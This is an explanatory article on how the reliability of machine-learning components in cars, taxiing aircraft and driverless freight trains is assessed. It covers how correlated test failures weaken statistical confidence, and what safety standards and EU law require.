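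In one example, the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 uses, and before testing the assessor is 75% confident that the software fails on at most one use in 100,000. If the tests are independent, each success raises the assessor's confidence that the software meets the requirement. If the assessor allows even a small chance that the test results are positively correlated, that confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero, even though the software never fails.

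A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a program has a one in 100,000 chance of failing each test, independently of the others. The assessor gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the chance of failure is slightly above one in 10,000 and the test results are perfectly correlated, so the program passes either all the tests or none.

| Clean tests | Confidence that the program meets the requirement |
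|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 98.9% |
| 100,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 0.4% |

A program that fails independently on one test in 100,000 would average ten failures in a million tests and almost certainly fail at least once. A million successes would therefore be evidence against independent failures at that rate, but the assessor would expect them if the tests were perfectly correlated. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) point out that with perfect correlation, a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 uses can pass any number of tests with a probability of almost 0.9999.

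An ordinary mistake in the test can produce perfect correlation. The program that generates the test scenes may leave out all the difficult ones, or the program that checks the answers may fail to register errors. A very long record without errors should make an assessor suspect such a mistake. More tests of the same kind won't show whether there is one, so it would be more useful to insert known errors and see whether the test detects them.

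Even after a moderate number of tests, a small doubt about whether they are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion. In another example, the software passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than about 5 uses in 100,000. If the assessor initially saw even a 0.35% chance that the tests were positively correlated, the method supports only a limit of one failure in ten uses, about 2,000 times weaker. The method deliberately assumes the worst case, and an assessor with more evidence about the software could rule out some of the pessimistic explanations.

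A few failures can help, because once a program has failed some tests and passed others, the tests can't be perfectly correlated, and confidence can eventually approach certainty. But the test must be much longer, especially if the failures come one after another. Confidence also holds up if the software may be completely free of faults, as a simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor might be. Salako and Zhao don't think this is realistic for automated cars, because the cars depend on imperfect machine learning.

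### From an aircraft's safety target to a network's miss rate

Engineers also need to turn a safety target for the whole system into a requirement that a network's developers can test. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. Aviation guidance allows such a failure once in 1,000 flight hours.

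The first step is to divide this allowance among the parts of the system. In an earlier fault tree, the share for missed signs was 4 in 10,000 flights. Pai keeps that study's assumption of two signs per flight, which halves the share to 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.

The second step is to calculate how many chances the network gets to detect the sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the camera has to detect a sign from 85 metres away. Allowing 3 seconds for the pilot to react and about 20 metres for braking leaves 19 metres, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds at top speed. In that time the network processes 12 pictures, and the system issues a warning if it detects the sign in at least 6 of them.

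The third step finds the highest miss rate per picture that still meets the target. The system fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more of the 12 pictures. If misses are independent, the network can miss up to 12.4% of pictures before the probability of failure exceeds the target of 2 in 10,000. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which leaves a margin. At that rate, the system would miss about one sign in 20,000.

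Finally, Pai calculates that the developers need 26,393 independent test pictures for a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points with at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding it. Current technology can easily produce a network that misses one picture in ten, so the whole chain looks encouraging.

It depends heavily on misses being independent within those 1.2 seconds. Pai acknowledges that successive pictures of the same sign are not independent. The paper defends the assumption for setting the requirement, but states that developers must not rely on it when they verify the finished system.

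Suppose a network misses exactly 10% of pictures, as required, but after each miss it has a 95% chance of missing the next picture too. It would miss 7 or more of the 12 pictures on about 9% of approaches, roughly 450 times the allowed rate, yet the developers could test it on 26,393 unrelated pictures and find nothing wrong.

Pai's list also includes the original requirement for each taxi operation, which developers can test directly. To show with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than 2 times in 10,000, they need about 15,000 separate approaches in which it detects the sign every time. This is feasible and needs no assumption about how errors follow one another within an approach, but the approaches have to differ in weather, light and airport. The test is practical only because a pilot provides a second layer of protection. If a missed sign could destroy the aircraft, the same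 test would take billions of approaches.

### Six channels on a freight train

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) try to meet a harder target. They consider freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. A train must not miss more than one obstacle in 10 million hours.

Their detector consists of three modules, each with two camera channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does, and the train stops unless all three modules report a clear track. The train therefore hits an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

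The study assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, in line with published results, and that an obstacle or badly degraded images occur twice a day. If the channels are independent, the calculation is as follows.

| | Chance of missing an obstacle | Misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module (two channels) | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

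Gleirscher and colleagues give the hourly rate of one module as 6 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the rate their inputs produce. Their final figure, however, is correct and almost 300 times better than the target. They conclude that such a detector could already be certified for slow freight trains, even if it used only cameras.

The final figure depends almost entirely on the channels missing obstacles independently of one another. The target allows the train to miss about one obstacle in 830,000. If one in 33,000 of a channel's misses had a cause that made all six channels miss the obstacle, those misses alone would reach that limit.

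Unequal difficulty would increase the risk far more than that. Suppose 8% of obstacles are difficult to detect, perhaps because they are small or the same colour as the track bed. If each channel misses half of these and none of the others, it still misses 4% overall, as the study assumes. But 1 in 64 of the difficult obstacles gets past all six channels, so the train overlooks an obstacle about once in 10,000 hours, 1,000 times as often as the target allows.

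Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that independence needs evidence, so they propose to identify which pixels each channel relied on for its decision and test statistically whether the two sets are related. If the sets are related, the developers would retrain the network or change its structure. The test could reveal channels that work in the same way, but it can't rule out shared misses, because two channels may rely on different parts of an image that both have too little contrast. In fog and snow, they expect at least one channel to detect that its images are degraded and stop the train.

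A direct test would need about 2.5 million different obstacles, with no obstacle missed by all six channels. A few hundred obstacles are enough to roughly estimate one channel's 4% miss rate. This difference is the reason for calculating the combined miss rate from the rates of single channels, but only the assumption that the channels miss independently justifies that step.

The extended report by Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reaches the same conclusion for freight trains and also considers driverless metro trains certifiable. It rules out certifying high-speed passenger trains for now, because existing obstacle detectors are reliable enough only up to 120 km/h.

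### What standards and laws require

Gleirscher and colleagues also faced a legal difficulty, because the European railway standard EN 50129 allows redundancy as a defence against random hardware faults but not against design faults or the imperfect results of machine learning. They therefore used ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, to assess the detector.

The car industry's rules contain a similar division. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction, but its numerical targets apply to random hardware faults. At the strictest level, a design must control at least 99% of the faults that could violate a safety goal on their own and at least 90% of those that could stay latent, with faults weighted by how often they occur. The remaining hardware faults must violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. Engineers can split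 a strict requirement between two redundant parts and develop each to a lower level, but they first have to show that the parts are sufficiently independent.

These percentages don't apply to a detector that misses an overturned truck while all its hardware works. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard. It requires manufacturers to look for conditions that expose the limits of a correctly working system, including weaknesses in several parts that cause harm only in combination. Manufacturers must also set and justify a criterion for acceptable risk, then show that the car meets it. The standard doesn't prescribe one failure rate for all cars, so manufacturers still have to address the problems of test length and independence.

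ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It adds guidance on training data, safety requirements for learned components, and monitoring those components after release. As a publicly available specification, it has a lower status than a full international standard.

EASA's certification rules for large aircraft limit single and latent failures much as the FAA's do. However, aviation software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead require more rigorous development for more critical functions. So there is no established way to handle a network that developers expect to be wrong on 10% of pictures. Pai notes that existing guidance doesn't explain how to derive such an error rate from a safety target.

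That guidance includes EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), which has a section on safety assessment but describes itself as neither definitive nor detailed. In November 2025, EASA followed it with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains specifications for trustworthy AI and is meant to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more advanced automation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation.

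The EU's AI Act sets broader requirements for high-risk systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) summarises Article 15 as requiring measures for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 calls for providers to make systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to do this. It gives no failure rate and doesn't specify how independent a backup has to be.

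Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. Instead, the Act requires the EU to take its requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws, as in EASA's proposal. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes an amendment that postponed the duties for systems the Act covers directly. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in road traffic management, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.
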